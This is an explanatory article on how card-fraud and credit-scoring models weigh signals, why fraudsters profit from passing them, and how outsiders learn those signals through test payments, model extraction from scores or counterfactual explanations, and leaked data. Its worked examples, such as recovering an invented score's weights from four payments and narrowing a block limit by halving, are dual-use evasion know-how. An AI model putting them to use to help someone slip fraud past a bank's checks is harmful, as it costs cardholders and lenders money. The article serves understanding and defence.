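# Why fraud-scoring and credit models are attractive targets, and how fraudsters learn the signals they weigh

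## How do fraud and credit models turn signals into decisions?

A fraud-scoring model estimates the probability that a payment is fraudulent, and a credit model estimates the probability that a borrower will fail to repay. Banks, card networks and lenders fit these models to past payments and loans with known outcomes, then apply them to new ones. The model's output is the *score*. Its inputs are *signals* ("features" in the research papers), such as the amount, the device or the length of a credit history. The *threshold* is the score at which the decision changes, for example from accepting a payment to blocking it. Many signals come from the person the decision is about, so anyone who wants a particular decision has a reason to find out what the model weighs.

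### A card payment

A card payment passes through other checks before it reaches the model. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues described five layers of control, based on the system their industrial partner ran. The terminal first checks the PIN, card status, balance and spending limit. Blocking rules, which are if-then statements that investigators write by hand, then refuse plainly suspicious requests. To stay fast, these rules use only the few details that arrive with the request (merchant, cardholder, amount, date and time).

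The system then computes *aggregated signals* from the customer's past behaviour, such as her average weekly spending, how many payments she makes in a day and where she last bought something. *Direct signals* come with the payment itself. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025), a paper on attacks against card-fraud detection, counts among them the card brand, the merchant's country and whatever the payer chooses, especially the amount. A payer sets the amount when paying, but the average of the last month depends on payments already made. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) lists this dependence among the constraints that limit an attacker's choices. Aggregated signals can also reveal that a payment is unusual for the customer, such as a purchase of 900 euros by someone who usually spends 40.

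Working systems use dozens or hundreds of signals. *Explainability Solution Space* (Mestre, Albert and colleagues, 2026) describes a card model at an unnamed European bank that uses 87, in four groups: the transaction's own attributes; location; device and authentication; and the count and sum of payments over the last hour, day and week, relative to the cardholder's habits. *FeatInsight* (2025) reports a fraud system with 784 signals, including seven-day totals, which it computes in under 20 milliseconds by keeping running sums in memory. Some newer models take the transaction history itself as input instead of summaries an engineer chose. Visa's *TREASURE* (2025) processes up to 512 past transactions, which for most cardholders covers more than two years.

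The model uses these signals to compute a score, usually an estimated probability of fraud. In the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues described, the bank authorises the payment before the model scores it, so a high score leads to a phone call and perhaps a blocked card. Other systems compute the score before authorisation. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer*, describe one such system at their employer, the payment company Ant International. Every card payment there triggers a scoring request, and the whole process, from fetching the history to the final decision, has to finish within 250 milliseconds. Fetching the history takes 50 to 60 milliseconds, and the model takes about 47 on average.

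The institution decides separately what to do with the score. Deng (2026) points out in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* that fraud departments rarely rely on a single threshold. With two thresholds, the system approves payments that score below the lower one, blocks those above the upper one and sends the rest to an analyst. Mestre and colleagues describe a variant in which the system either blocks flagged payments automatically or queues them for review, depending on the model's confidence and the amount.

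The threshold often depends on how many alerts analysts have time to check. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues assumed, in agreement with their partner, that investigators could check 100 cards a day, while their larger dataset averages about 185,000 payments a day. In their simplified model, the alerts are the day's riskiest payments, up to the number investigators can handle, so a payment that raises an alert on a quiet day might not raise one on a busy day. Ant International intervened on a fixed share of payments, the top 0.5% by score. During a stage of its trial in which the models scored payments without acting on them, the new model's top 0.5% contained 29.8% of the payments that later proved bad, compared with 7.4% for the older model, which Ant periodically refitted. These are the company's own measurements, but they show that much fraud can fall below the threshold even when a model ranks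 payments well.

### Why fraud is rare in the data, and where labels come from

Very few card payments are fraudulent. According to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, people made about 111 billion payments in 2024 with cards issued in the European Economic Area, of which 17 million were fraudulent, or 0.015% (one in 6,500). The rate was higher for remote payments, such as online purchases, at 0.068%. In the two datasets of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, which contain only online purchases from 2013 to 2015, about 0.2% of purchases were fraudulent.

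Such rarity makes accuracy a useless measure, since a model that approved every payment would be right 99.985% of the time. It also makes false positives, the genuine payments that a model wrongly rejects, hard to avoid. Suppose a model caught every fraud and wrongly flagged only 1% of genuine payments. At one fraud in 6,500 it would still raise about 65 false alarms for each real one. The profile by Mestre and colleagues gives a less extreme picture: 4.2 million payments a day, 0.08% of them fraudulent, with the model catching 83% of frauds and 71% of its flags being correct. If those rates held in live traffic, the bank would flag some 3,900 payments a day, of which about 1,100 would be genuine, and would miss nearly 600 frauds. (The authors call the system "representative", so the figures are best taken as an illustration.)

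To improve, a model needs *labels*, the later findings that a payment was or was not fraud. Investigators supply some by calling cardholders whose payments triggered alerts. These labels are recent, but they cover only cards that the system had already flagged. Cardholders supply others when they dispute a charge. Every remaining payment counts as genuine after a set time without a complaint, perhaps a month. A fraud that both the model and the cardholder missed therefore enters the training data labeled as genuine.

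Dal Pozzolo and colleagues retrained their model daily on this mixture. Because frauds are rare, they gave each component of the model all the frauds in its training set but only a random sample of the genuine payments. They also trained one classifier on the investigators' findings and another on the older, complete labels, then averaged their outputs. They reasoned that in a single training set the old labels would far outnumber the recent ones, and might reflect tactics that fraudsters had since abandoned.

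### A loan application

A loan application starts with what the applicant states, typically the loan amount and purpose, and their income and employment. The lender then usually buys data from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of how people borrow and repay. *LendNova* (Shamsi, Novokmet and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Canadian firm Wealthsimple, describes these records as dense coded lines about accounts, debts in collection and inquiries, which are records of earlier credit applications. Bureaus condense the lines into a few thousand signals, such as the age of accounts or the share of available credit in use. Lenders buy only a small share of these signals because they are expensive.

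Whether a signal should raise or lower the estimated risk is mostly common sense, and lenders often build that direction into the model. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) gives an example scorecard, based on 150,000 borrowers, in which higher income must lower the estimated risk and every past late payment must raise it. More open loans also raise it, except that having none does not count as safest, because a person who has never borrowed has little or no repayment history.

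Lenders turn scores into decisions much as payment systems do. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Credit Risk Assessment using Machine Learning* (2025) presents a prototype that uses an applicant's estimated probability of default to place them in a low, moderate or high band, which leads to approval, human review or rejection, respectively. The band can also determine the interest rate, so a better score may benefit even an applicant who is certain to be approved.

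Labels for credit models come from repayment, so lenders have to wait for them. Shamsi and colleagues counted a customer as bad if, within 18 months, a new credit card account fell 90 days behind or the lender wrote off the debt. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026), which uses data from the Danish lender Nykredit, defines default over the following 12 months to match banking regulation. Fraud labels can arrive sooner because a fraud model scores a single event, which the cardholder may confirm or dispute the same day, while a credit model scores a person, whose conduct over the next year or more determines the label.

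Default is also far more common than card fraud. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses records of 390,644 applications from 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender. The company made 53,367 loans, and 8,644 of the borrowers (16%) defaulted, which is about a thousand times the European rate of card fraud. Nobody knows whether the other 337,277 applicants would have repaid, since they never received a loan. A bank that blocks a card payment, by contrast, can call the customer to find out whether it was genuine.

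The inputs to fraud and credit models are nonetheless becoming more similar. In *PRAGMA*, Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026) trained one model on 26 million customer records from the financial company Revolut and adapted it to credit scoring and fraud detection, among other tasks. The same card payments and app activity can inform both decisions, though each task still needs its own labels.

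### An invented payment score

A small example makes the arithmetic visible. The following score is invented: no bank uses it, and its numbers come from no real system.

z = −4 + 1.5 × (new payee) + 1.2 × (unfamiliar device) + 0.8 × (amount ÷ usual amount − 1)

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

The first two signals equal 1 if the description fits and 0 otherwise. The second line turns z, which can be any number, into a probability between 0 and 1. The bank blocks a payment that scores 0.30 or more, which corresponds to a z of about −0.85 or more. Only the payment amount itself is a direct signal. The three signals in the model all depend on the customer's history, because the bank has to know whom she has paid before, from which devices, and how much she usually spends.

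A payment of the usual amount to a known payee from a familiar device has z = −4 and a score of 0.02, and it goes through. Now take a payment of four times the usual amount, to a new payee, from an unfamiliar device:

z = −4 + 1.5 + 1.2 + 0.8 × 3 = 1.1

The payment scores 0.75, above the bank's threshold of 0.30, so the bank blocks it. A thief who had taken over the account would get this score, but so would the customer herself if she had just bought a new phone and was paying a roofer for the first time. The formula can't distinguish the two. If the probabilities are accurate, 25 out of 100 payments that score 0.75 are genuine, as are 70 out of 100 that score 0.30. Blocking a payment at 0.30 makes sense only if the bank would rather stop seven genuine payments than let three fraudulent ones through.

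The example is simpler than real models because each signal adds a fixed amount to z, whatever the other signals are. The bank model that Mestre and colleagues profile combines 250 decision trees, so the effect of a large payment may depend on the device or the country. In both models, a change in the signals can move a payment across the threshold even though the fraud itself has not changed.

### Attacks and the people behind them

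*Evasion* means altering an input so that a working model misclassifies it. *Poisoning* means feeding a model misleading training examples. A *backdoor* is a hidden rule planted in a model that produces a chosen output when a secret pattern appears in the input. *Probing* means submitting inputs to learn from the resulting decisions. How much an attacker needs to probe depends on what they already know. A white-box attacker knows exactly how the target model works, a grey-box attacker knows part of it, and a black-box attacker knows nothing about it.

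These terms describe methods, not the people who use them. The clearest case is a criminal who uses someone else's identity or card. Most card fraud is of this kind, and the EBA and ECB found that the fraudster issued the payment order himself in more than 90% of card fraud by value. For bank transfers, by contrast, 74% of fraud by value in 2024 came from criminals who manipulated the account holder into paying. In such cases the identity is genuine, and the device quite possibly is too.

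An applicant who applies under her own name but overstates her income is *gaming* the model, which means changing a signal without changing the risk it is meant to measure. Gaming need not involve a lie, since people can change some recorded behaviour without becoming more likely to repay. An honest applicant who pays off an old debt before applying may also want a better score, but he has made a real improvement to his finances, and the lender would want its model to reward him.

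Repayment data do not distinguish between a borrower who was an impostor, one who lied about her income, and one who told the truth and then lost her job. Shamsi and colleagues classed a borrower as bad if the account was 90 days overdue or the lender had written it off, whatever the reason.

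## Why is passing the score worth a fraudster's effort?

A fraudster who gets past a fraud or credit model immediately gains something of value. An approved card payment gives him goods he can sell, and an approved loan application gives him cash or a credit line. By contrast, a spammer who gets a message past a filter still needs someone to fall for it.

The bank also scores every customer with the same model, so a combination of signals that passes once will probably pass again until the bank changes something. The ECB (2026) counted 83.5 billion non-cash payments in the euro area in the second half of 2025, 57% of them by card, or about 260 million card payments a day. Staff can check only a tiny share of them. The same combination might even pass at several banks. Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise*, warn that models trained on the same historical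 data will miss the same new kinds of fraud. They draw an analogy with the American property company Zillow, whose models for valuing, buying and reselling houses all assumed that prices would keep rising and failed together in 2021. The warning is plausible for banks, but the analogy doesn't show how often their models make the same mistakes.

Fraudsters also lose little when they fail. A failed online payment or application often loses them only one stolen card number or identity, whereas a burglar who sets off an alarm risks arrest.

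### Profit per attempt

Let p be the chance that an attempt passes, G what the fraudster gains if it does, and c what each attempt costs him. On average he makes

profit per attempt = pG − c

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a payment that passes is worth 500 euros and an attempt costs 8 euros, mostly for the stolen card details. If 2% of attempts pass, the fraudster makes an average of 0.02 × 500 − 8 = 2 euros per attempt. If he learns enough about the model to raise the pass rate to 20%, he makes 0.20 × 500 − 8 = 92 euros. Ten times as many attempts pass, but his profit is 46 times as high, because the cost of an attempt falls from 80% of the average takings to 8%.

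The fraudster breaks even when the pass rate p equals c ÷ G, which is 1.6% here. If a bank cut the pass rate from 2% to 1%, his profit of 2 euros would become a loss of 3, even though some attempts would still get through.

Suppose a fraudster spends 1,800 euros, counting failed test payments and his own time, to learn about the model. If the higher pass rate earns him an extra 90 euros per attempt, he recovers that cost after 20 attempts. After that, the pattern he learned is nearly free to use.

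If c fell from 8 euros to 2, knowing the model would still be worth 90 euros per attempt. A fraudster who knew nothing about it would make 8 euros per attempt instead of 2, and one who knew it well would make 98. Jagtiani and colleagues report that generative AI has sharply cut the cost of convincing fake voices, images and video, which lowers c for frauds that need them. Generative AI may also raise p. FedPayments Improvement's *Transforming Fraud Detection with Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve article, says that advanced schemes can imitate normal transaction behaviour to get past risk-scoring models, though it gives no case or figure.

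A fraudster can also accept a smaller G in return for a higher p. In the invented payment score, the thief's payment of four times the usual amount scored 0.75. A payment of one and a half times the usual amount would have scored 0.29, just under the threshold of 0.30.

Real card fraud has moved towards smaller sums. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, which uses data from British banks and other payment firms, shows that the average loss per card fraud case fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025, while the number of cases more than doubled between 2016 and 2025. UK Finance attributes the smaller losses to extra authentication, such as one-time passcodes. The EBA and ECB found that the average fraudulent card payment in the European Economic Area (EEA) was 76 euros in 2024, and suggest that fraudsters may keep amounts low to avoid detection or authentication. The amounts alone don't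 establish that motive, since they may also reflect the price of the goods a thief wanted.

### What eats into the profit

The formula treats every attempt the same, but stolen cards, fraud patterns and routes for moving the money all eventually stop working. An issuer may block a card after one suspicious payment, or before the thief has tried it. In 2025, UK Finance's intelligence unit sent 2.77 million compromised card numbers to the card issuers.

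Patterns stop working because successful frauds become training data. Once cardholders dispute the payments, the bank has labelled examples of the pattern, and a retrained model can learn to recognise it. The more often a fraudster uses a pattern, the more examples he supplies. If the pattern stopped working after ten attempts, the fraudster in the example would recover only half of the 1,800 euros he had spent finding it. How quickly a pattern stops working depends on the label delay and how often the bank retrains its model.

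Getting the money out adds further costs. A thief who buys goods has to resell them, usually at a loss, and one who makes transfers needs mule accounts, bank accounts that criminals use to receive and move stolen funds. UK Finance recorded the disruption of 12,438 money mules in 2025. Suppose these costs leave the fraudster with 200 of his 500 euros. At a pass rate of 2% he now loses 4 euros per attempt on average, but at 20% he still makes 32. Pressure on mules and resellers therefore drives out fraudsters who rarely pass the score well before those who have learned how to pass it.

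Victims sometimes recover the money before the fraudster can spend it, but this may be getting harder. Jagtiani and colleagues cite a survey by the Association for Financial Professionals in which 22% of organisations recovered at least three quarters of the money they lost to payment fraud in 2024, down from 41% the year before.

### What the official figures count

UK Finance puts total losses to payment fraud in the UK at £1.28 billion in 2025, 4% more than in 2024. The EBA and ECB put fraudulent payments in the EEA at €4.2 billion in 2024, up 17%. The main components are:

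| Fraud | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| UK cards, 2025 | £594.9 million | Payments and withdrawals that the holder of a UK-issued card did not authorise |
| – remote purchases | £423.5 million | Stolen card details used online, by phone or by mail order |
| – account takeover | £37.8 million | A criminal takes over someone's genuine card account |
| – third-party applications | £16.1 million | A criminal opens a card account in someone else's name, with stolen or fake documents |
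| UK remote banking, 2025 | £104.4 million | A criminal gets into an account online, by phone or through an app and transfers money |
| UK authorised payments, 2025 | £576.4 million | The account holder makes the payment because a criminal has deceived him |
| EEA cards, 2024 | €1.3 billion | Fraudulent payments with cards issued in the EEA |
| EEA credit transfers, 2024 | €2.5 billion | Fraudulent transfers, whether the fraudster or a deceived customer ordered them |

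The UK totals include money that a bank later recovered. They cover only cases in which someone lost money, and each card or account is a separate case, so a person who loses money on two cards appears twice.

UK Finance groups account takeover and third-party applications together as card ID theft, which totalled £54.0 million. Application fraud is a small part of the total, but each case is worth about £760, compared with £132 for a remote purchase. The application figure covers only card accounts, so it excludes loans. It also excludes people who lie on applications in their own names, so it captures almost none of what lenders lose when applicants overstate their income.

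More recent totals show fraud still rising. Sigmalive's *Payment fraud losses surge 16% in Cyprus to €3.7m*, a news report on Central Bank of Cyprus data, puts the euro area total at €1.9 billion in the second half of 2025, up 8%. In Ireland, the value of fraudulent payments rose by 27% in 2025 although their number barely changed, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026).

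None of these figures shows how much was lost to model evasion alone. A fraud report records that a payment was fraudulent, and perhaps how the thief got the card details, but not whether he chose the amount, merchant or device to get past a model.

UK Finance reports that banks stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025. The other 30p is the share of money that got past all the banks' controls together, including authentication and the work of bank staff, so it doesn't show how often attempts pass the fraud score.

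The second number concerns European payments that skip authentication. EU rules generally require customers to prove their identity when they pay electronically, for instance with a passcode and a registered phone, but a bank may waive this for remote payments that its risk analysis rates low-risk. In 2024 this exemption accounted for 29% of the remote card payments made without such authentication. In the EBA and ECB's data, fraud made up between 0.08% and 0.09% of the value of these exempt payments, almost the same as for remote card payments as a whole (0.091%). The EBA and ECB think fraudsters may be targeting payments that qualify for common exemptions. That would be evasion, but payments that skip a security check are also easier to abuse when fraudsters aren't targeting exemptions, and the data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

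### The American pandemic loans

In spring 2020 the US government started the Paycheck Protection Program, which offered small businesses forgivable loans so they could keep paying their employees. Private lenders approved the applications in return for fees, and the government guaranteed the loans. The programme grew to more than 11 million loans worth about $800 billion.

Many loan applications went through financial technology companies, or fintechs, which took them online and processed them largely with software. In December 2022 a subcommittee of the House of Representatives published a 130-page report on these companies, *We Are Not the Fraud Police*. The subcommittee found that fintechs lacked fraud controls and pursued high fees, according to the news organisation ProPublica. Several banks admitted that they had no formal programme to monitor their fintech partners or to detect fraud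 in the loans those partners submitted, the trade publication Banking Dive reported.

An applicant could gain tens of thousands of dollars by filling in a form, with a good chance of approval. Lenders had little reason to reduce that chance, since they earned fees on the loans and taxpayers stood to bear the losses. The Financial Technology Report, an industry publication, estimates that 1.4 million loans, or about one in eight, showed signs of fraud. These loans were worth $64 billion in total, an average of about $46,000 each. Signs of fraud don't prove fraud, so some of the loans may have been sound.

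People disagree about how much blame the fintechs deserve. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that the subcommittee discussed twelve of them but described only four as sources of fraud. Michigan Public (2022) reported that one of the four, Bluevine, told NPR it had adapted to fraud threats better than the others. HotAir's opinion piece *The surprising scapegoats for PPP fraud* (2022) blames Congress and the Small Business Administration, which had deliberately removed upfront checks to get the money out quickly. Loan volume matters too. Schwellenbach, a witness before the Senate's small-business committee, quoted the subcommittee's finding that by the end of 2021 nine of the ten largest lenders in the programme were fintechs or worked with them. Lenders of that size would have handled a great deal of fraud even with average controls.

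The pandemic loans are better evidence that easy approvals attract fraud than that fraudsters study models, because applicants don't need to learn which signals count when the checks are this weak.

### When the customer makes the payment

A fraudster can also target the customer instead of the model. In *authorised push payment fraud*, the victim sends the money himself, perhaps for a car that does not exist or into a fictitious investment fund. These scams made up only 6% of British fraud cases in 2025 but 45% of the money lost. In the EEA in 2024, criminals manipulated the payer in 74% of credit transfer fraud but only about 9% of remote card payment fraud. The credit transfer share works out at about €1.85 billion, or 44% of all payment fraud in the EEA.

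The bank may still score such a payment, but many of the signals are genuine. The customer logs in as usual, on her own phone, and confirms the payment herself. In the invented score, a thief on an unfamiliar device could take one and a half times the usual amount before the bank blocked him. The customer can send a new payee three times the usual amount and get the same score of 0.29. After that the payee is no longer new, and four times the usual amount scores only 0.17. UK Finance notes that investment scams often start with small payments that don't look unusual, which makes later, larger ones harder to detect. Victims of romance scams made 9.7 payments on average.

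Banks have had some success against scams in which the victim means to pay a real company but a criminal substitutes his own account details, because checking the payee's name can expose the switch. These scams and those in which the criminal poses as the police or a bank together fell from over half of authorised fraud losses in 2020 to under a quarter in 2025. But victims who trust the payee often ignore warnings, and losses to purchase, investment, romance and advance-fee scams rose by 35% to £437 million. UK Finance's current figures show that British losses to authorised fraud rose by 5% in 2024 and 19% in 2025, whereas Jagtiani and colleagues reported a 2% fall in 2024 and credited it to real-time monitoring and intervention.

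Who bears the loss makes no difference to the fraudster, but it should affect how hard a bank tries to stop him. Customers in the EEA bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers in 2024. UK rules introduced in October 2024 require payment firms to reimburse most victims of authorised fraud, and in the first year victims got back 88% of the losses covered.

Fraud that the statistics class as unauthorised can also involve deception. UK Finance describes criminals who trick customers into revealing one-time passcodes, then use the codes to pay online or add the card to a digital wallet. Because the criminal, not the customer, makes the payment, the loss counts as card fraud and is not included in the 45%.

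## How do outsiders learn which signals count?

People outside a bank or lender can learn about its model from its decisions, the reasons it gives for refusing loans, leaked data, indiscreet employees, and the software that collects signals on a customer's phone or computer. Each source reveals different information. For example, an approved payment shows that one combination of signals passed but not why, and a refusal letter may list the signals that mattered without giving the threshold.

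### Approvals and refusals

In the example of the invented payment score, a thief might want to know how much he can send to a new payee from an unfamiliar device. He guesses that the bank would accept the customer's usual amount and block five times as much. If he tries three times the usual amount, a refusal puts the limit below three and an approval puts it above, so either result halves the range. Each further payment in the middle of the remaining range halves it again, so after k payments the range is 4 ÷ 2^k times the usual amount wide. For a customer who usually spends 40 euros, five payments would narrow the limit to a 5-euro range.

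This only works if the limit stays fixed, and in the invented score it moves. Once a payment has gone through and the payee is no longer new, the limit rises from about 1.6 to about 3.4 times the customer's usual amount. If the bank also starts to treat the device as familiar, the limit reaches 4.9 times. The thief's payments also change the usual amount itself, so the answers he got earlier no longer show where the limit is.

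Refusals are also ambiguous, because the card may have too little money on it or a blocking rule may have stopped the payment before the model scored it. An approval reveals nothing about the score if the bank scores payments only after authorising them, as in Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' system. The thief then learns that something went wrong only when the card stops working.

The best-documented form of probing is *card testing*, which the card networks call enumeration. Visa's *Biannual Threats Report* (2025) defines it as the use of automated online payments to guess a card's full number, security code or expiry date. An approval confirms that the details belong to a working card. Visa (2024) put the resulting fraud losses at $1.1 billion a year, based on data from its 2023 financial year, and found that 33% of accounts whose details criminals obtained this way suffered fraud within five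 days.

Card testing rose worldwide to a peak in November 2024. Help Net Security's *The new economics of fraud* reports that losses were 16% lower in the second half of 2025 than a year earlier. Visa (2026) attributes most of this fall to its own operations centre, which blocked tens of millions of suspected frauds. Visa sells a product against card testing, and no outside body has published comparable figures.

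Criminals often don't use the cards straight away. The autumn edition of Visa's *Biannual Threats Report* (2025) analysed card data recovered from two criminal marketplaces and linked between 85% and 93% of the exposed accounts to card testing at least 12 months earlier. According to Visa, criminals build up stocks of working cards slowly, then spend quickly before fraud controls can respond.

Criminals who test cards learn mostly which cards work, not how fraud models score payments. A small test payment that goes through doesn't show whether the bank would accept 400 euros at an electronics shop. The $1.1 billion therefore measures the damage done with working card numbers, and is weak evidence of how well criminals understand fraud scores. Testing also leaves a pattern that a model can learn to detect. Visa trained a model on more than 15 billion transactions to estimate, within 20 milliseconds,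 the likelihood that an online payment is part of a card-testing attack.

### Learning a whole model from its answers

Research on copying models goes back to spam filters. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how much an attacker could learn from yes-or-no answers alone. Their attacker starts with one input that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, and he knows how much he gives up with each change to the input. In card fraud, for example, a fraudster might give up a purchase because it looks suspicious. The attacker only needs to find the change that gets his input through while giving up the least, so he doesn't have to copy the whole model.

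Lowd and Meek focused on linear models, which add up weighted signals as the invented score does. Their method finds an input at the threshold, then measures how much one signal must change to offset a change in another. Under the invented score, a payment to a known payee can reach 4.9 times the usual amount from a familiar device but only 3.4 times from an unfamiliar one. An unfamiliar device therefore lowers the limit by 1.5 times the usual amount (1.2 ÷ 0.8), and a new payee lowers it by nearly 1.9 times the usual amount.

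Yes-or-no answers can't reveal more about the weights than these ratios, because the bank could double every weight and the constant, move the threshold to match, and still make the same decisions. The ratios are still enough for a fraudster to work out which change takes the least effort.

Lowd and Meek proved that when signals can take any value and the effort of changing one is proportional to the size of the change, an attacker needs to change only the signal with the most weight per unit of effort. He can get as close as he likes to the solution that takes the least effort, and the number of answers he needs from the model grows at a manageable rate as the model gets larger.

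Signals with only two values, such as whether a device is familiar, are harder to learn. Even finding out whether such a signal can ever affect a decision is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Yet if every change is equally hard to make, an attacker can still find a way past the model with at most twice as many changes as necessary, without learning exactly which signals count.

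To test this, Lowd and Meek trained two spam filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and simulated a spammer who disguised a message by changing its words. The typical successful run needed at most 17% more changes than the minimum. The median number of test messages ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the list of words the spammer could use. A spammer can send test messages to his own mailbox for almost nothing, but at the 8 euros per attempt assumed earlier, 9,000 test payments would cost a card fraudster 72,000 euros. Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse, though, and expected that knowledge of the field would considerably reduce the number of tests needed.

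Exact scores give away far more than yes-or-no answers. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, studied online services that return a probability with each prediction. For a logistic model, the type used in the invented score, one line of algebra turns the score back into z:

ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = z = constant + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The attacker knows the signals x, because he chose them, and he knows the score. The unknowns are the n weights and the constant, n + 1 numbers in all. Each exact score gives him one linear equation, so n + 1 scores are enough, provided that no equation follows from the others. The invented score has three signals, so four payments reveal the whole model:

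| Payment | Score | z | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual amount, known payee, familiar device | 0.0180 | −4.0 | The constant is −4 |
| The same, but to a new payee | 0.0759 | −2.5 | A new payee adds 1.5 |
| The same, but from an unfamiliar device | 0.0573 | −2.8 | An unfamiliar device adds 1.2 |
| The same, but twice the usual amount | 0.0392 | −3.2 | Each extra multiple of the usual amount adds 0.8 |

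Each of the last three payments differs from the top one in a single signal, and the bank would approve all four. Someone who saw only the approvals couldn't tell whether the device mattered.

Tramèr and colleagues found the same contrast in their experiments. They needed 41 exact scores on average, and at most 113, to copy logistic models trained on public datasets. When the models returned only decisions, the researchers needed an average of 827 answers to build a copy that agreed with the original on more than 99% of tested inputs. That is roughly 20 yes-or-no answers per unknown number, instead of one exact score. Lowd and Meek's method needed about 2,050 answers.

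Models other than logistic ones can also be copied. Tramèr and colleagues trained a decision tree on 1,000 German credit records and put it on BigML, a commercial prediction service. Using another account, they copied it exactly with 1,150 queries in under 11 minutes. The tree sorted applicants into 26 groups, which the researchers could tell apart because the service returned a different confidence figure for almost every group.

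A bank's model is much harder to copy. The prediction services accepted any input, even one with missing values. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, a 2022 survey of model stealing, notes that solving equations in this way requires knowing the type of model but doesn't require realistic inputs. A bank doesn't show a payer the score, and every test payment has to come from a real card with its own history. The card model that Mestre and colleagues profile uses 87 signals and isn't linear. Even if it were, copying it at 20 answers per unknown would take about 1,760 payments.

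However, an attacker may not need a copy of the model. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) describes attacks that use only a model's decisions to find altered inputs that pass. They often succeed more than 95% of the time in the laboratory, where attackers don't lose a card when they guess wrong.

### The reasons lenders must give

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that rejects an applicant to state the principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, more than four reasons are unlikely to help her, and the lender may name a factor, such as "length of residence", without explaining how it counted against her. The applicant can therefore learn which signals hurt her most, but not their weights or the threshold for approval.

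The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to disclose a credit bureau's score if it contributed to the refusal. Tramèr and colleagues used exact numbers of this kind. But bureau models draw on long credit histories, which an applicant cannot change at will to get a new equation.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the American regulator, applied the duty to complex models in two circulars. The 2022 circular stated that lenders may not use a model so opaque that they can't give specific reasons. The 2023 circular added that lenders may not tick the nearest item on the regulator's sample form if the real reason was something else. The duty comes from the statute and Regulation B, so it applies whether or not the circulars remain in force. Regulation B generally doesn't cover the refusal of a single card purchase, so someone whose payment is blocked usually gets no list of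 reasons.

European law can require a fuller explanation. In case C-203/22, which the EU Court of Justice decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that the explanation would expose a trade secret, it must submit the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's.

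SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, has published the twelve criteria behind its new score and the points for each. They include the age of a person's oldest credit card, the time at the current address, recent credit inquiries and missed payments. Consumers can add up the points themselves, so anyone trying to manipulate the score has white-box knowledge of how it is calculated. They still don't know what score a particular lender requires or what else it considers. Many of the criteria, such as the age of the oldest credit card, also take years to improve.

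### Copying a model from its explanations

The EU court thought it might be enough to give what computer scientists call a *counterfactual explanation*, which describes a similar input that would have led to a different decision. Suppose the bank blocks a payment of four times the usual amount and explains that it would have accepted just under 1.6 times. The thief would then know the limit more precisely than from the five test payments.

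*Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (2020) showed how to use such explanations to train a surrogate, the attacker's imitation of the model. The surrogate learns from both the original inputs and the counterfactuals, which lie close to where the decision changes. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, reports that the surrogate agreed with the target in about 93% of cases after 1,000 queries. The target was trained on Adult, a public dataset for predicting people's income. The attacker knew how each signal was distributed, but not how the signals were related.

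Giving several different counterfactuals per query produced an even better copy. This is a problem for lenders because several options are also more useful to an honest applicant, who may be unable to raise her income but able to ask for a smaller loan.

Later studies recovered some models exactly. Recovering a decision tree exactly requires a service that returns the nearest counterfactual within limits the attacker chooses. Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CUTPURSE*, consider such services rare in practice.

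Magara and colleagues also tested explanations that rank the signals that most influenced a decision, which are closer to the American list of reasons. They compared a published attack that uses this ranking to choose which signals to vary next with a version that chooses at random. Across six datasets and five types of model, the ranking gave no consistent advantage.

A by-product of LIME, a common explanation tool, did help. LIME divides each numerical signal into ranges, and knowing their boundaries improved the copy's agreement with the target by up to 41 percentage points. But by default these boundaries are the quartiles of a data sample, so an attacker with similar data can calculate them himself. Magara and colleagues built an attack that did so and used no explanations. On models with numerical signals, its copies agreed with the target 7 percentage points more often than those of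 the published attack.

These results suggest that a list of reasons adds little for someone who wants to copy a model. The experiments assumed an attacker who sees probabilities, knows the type of model and has similar data, so a rejected applicant is in a much weaker position. But she may not want a copy, and if she is willing to lie, a letter that lists "income" as a reason is enough to show her which answer to change.

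Applicants also can't test a credit model by applying a thousand times, because each application normally adds an inquiry to their record, and recent inquiries can affect the score, as SCHUFA's criteria show. A fraudster can spread applications over many stolen identities, but each identity has its own credit history, so he is no longer varying one signal at a time.

### Leaked data, employees and code on the customer's device

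Stolen account records can reveal signals that test payments cannot, because a thief who has a customer's statements can estimate many of the bank's aggregated signals. Carminati and colleagues (2020) studied attacks on bank fraud detection. In Lunghi and colleagues' summary of the study, even the least informed attacker had the card's previous transactions and a dataset similar to the bank's. He trained a surrogate model on the dataset and chose the time and amount of his payments to get past it. A better-informed attacker also knew which signals the bank computed.

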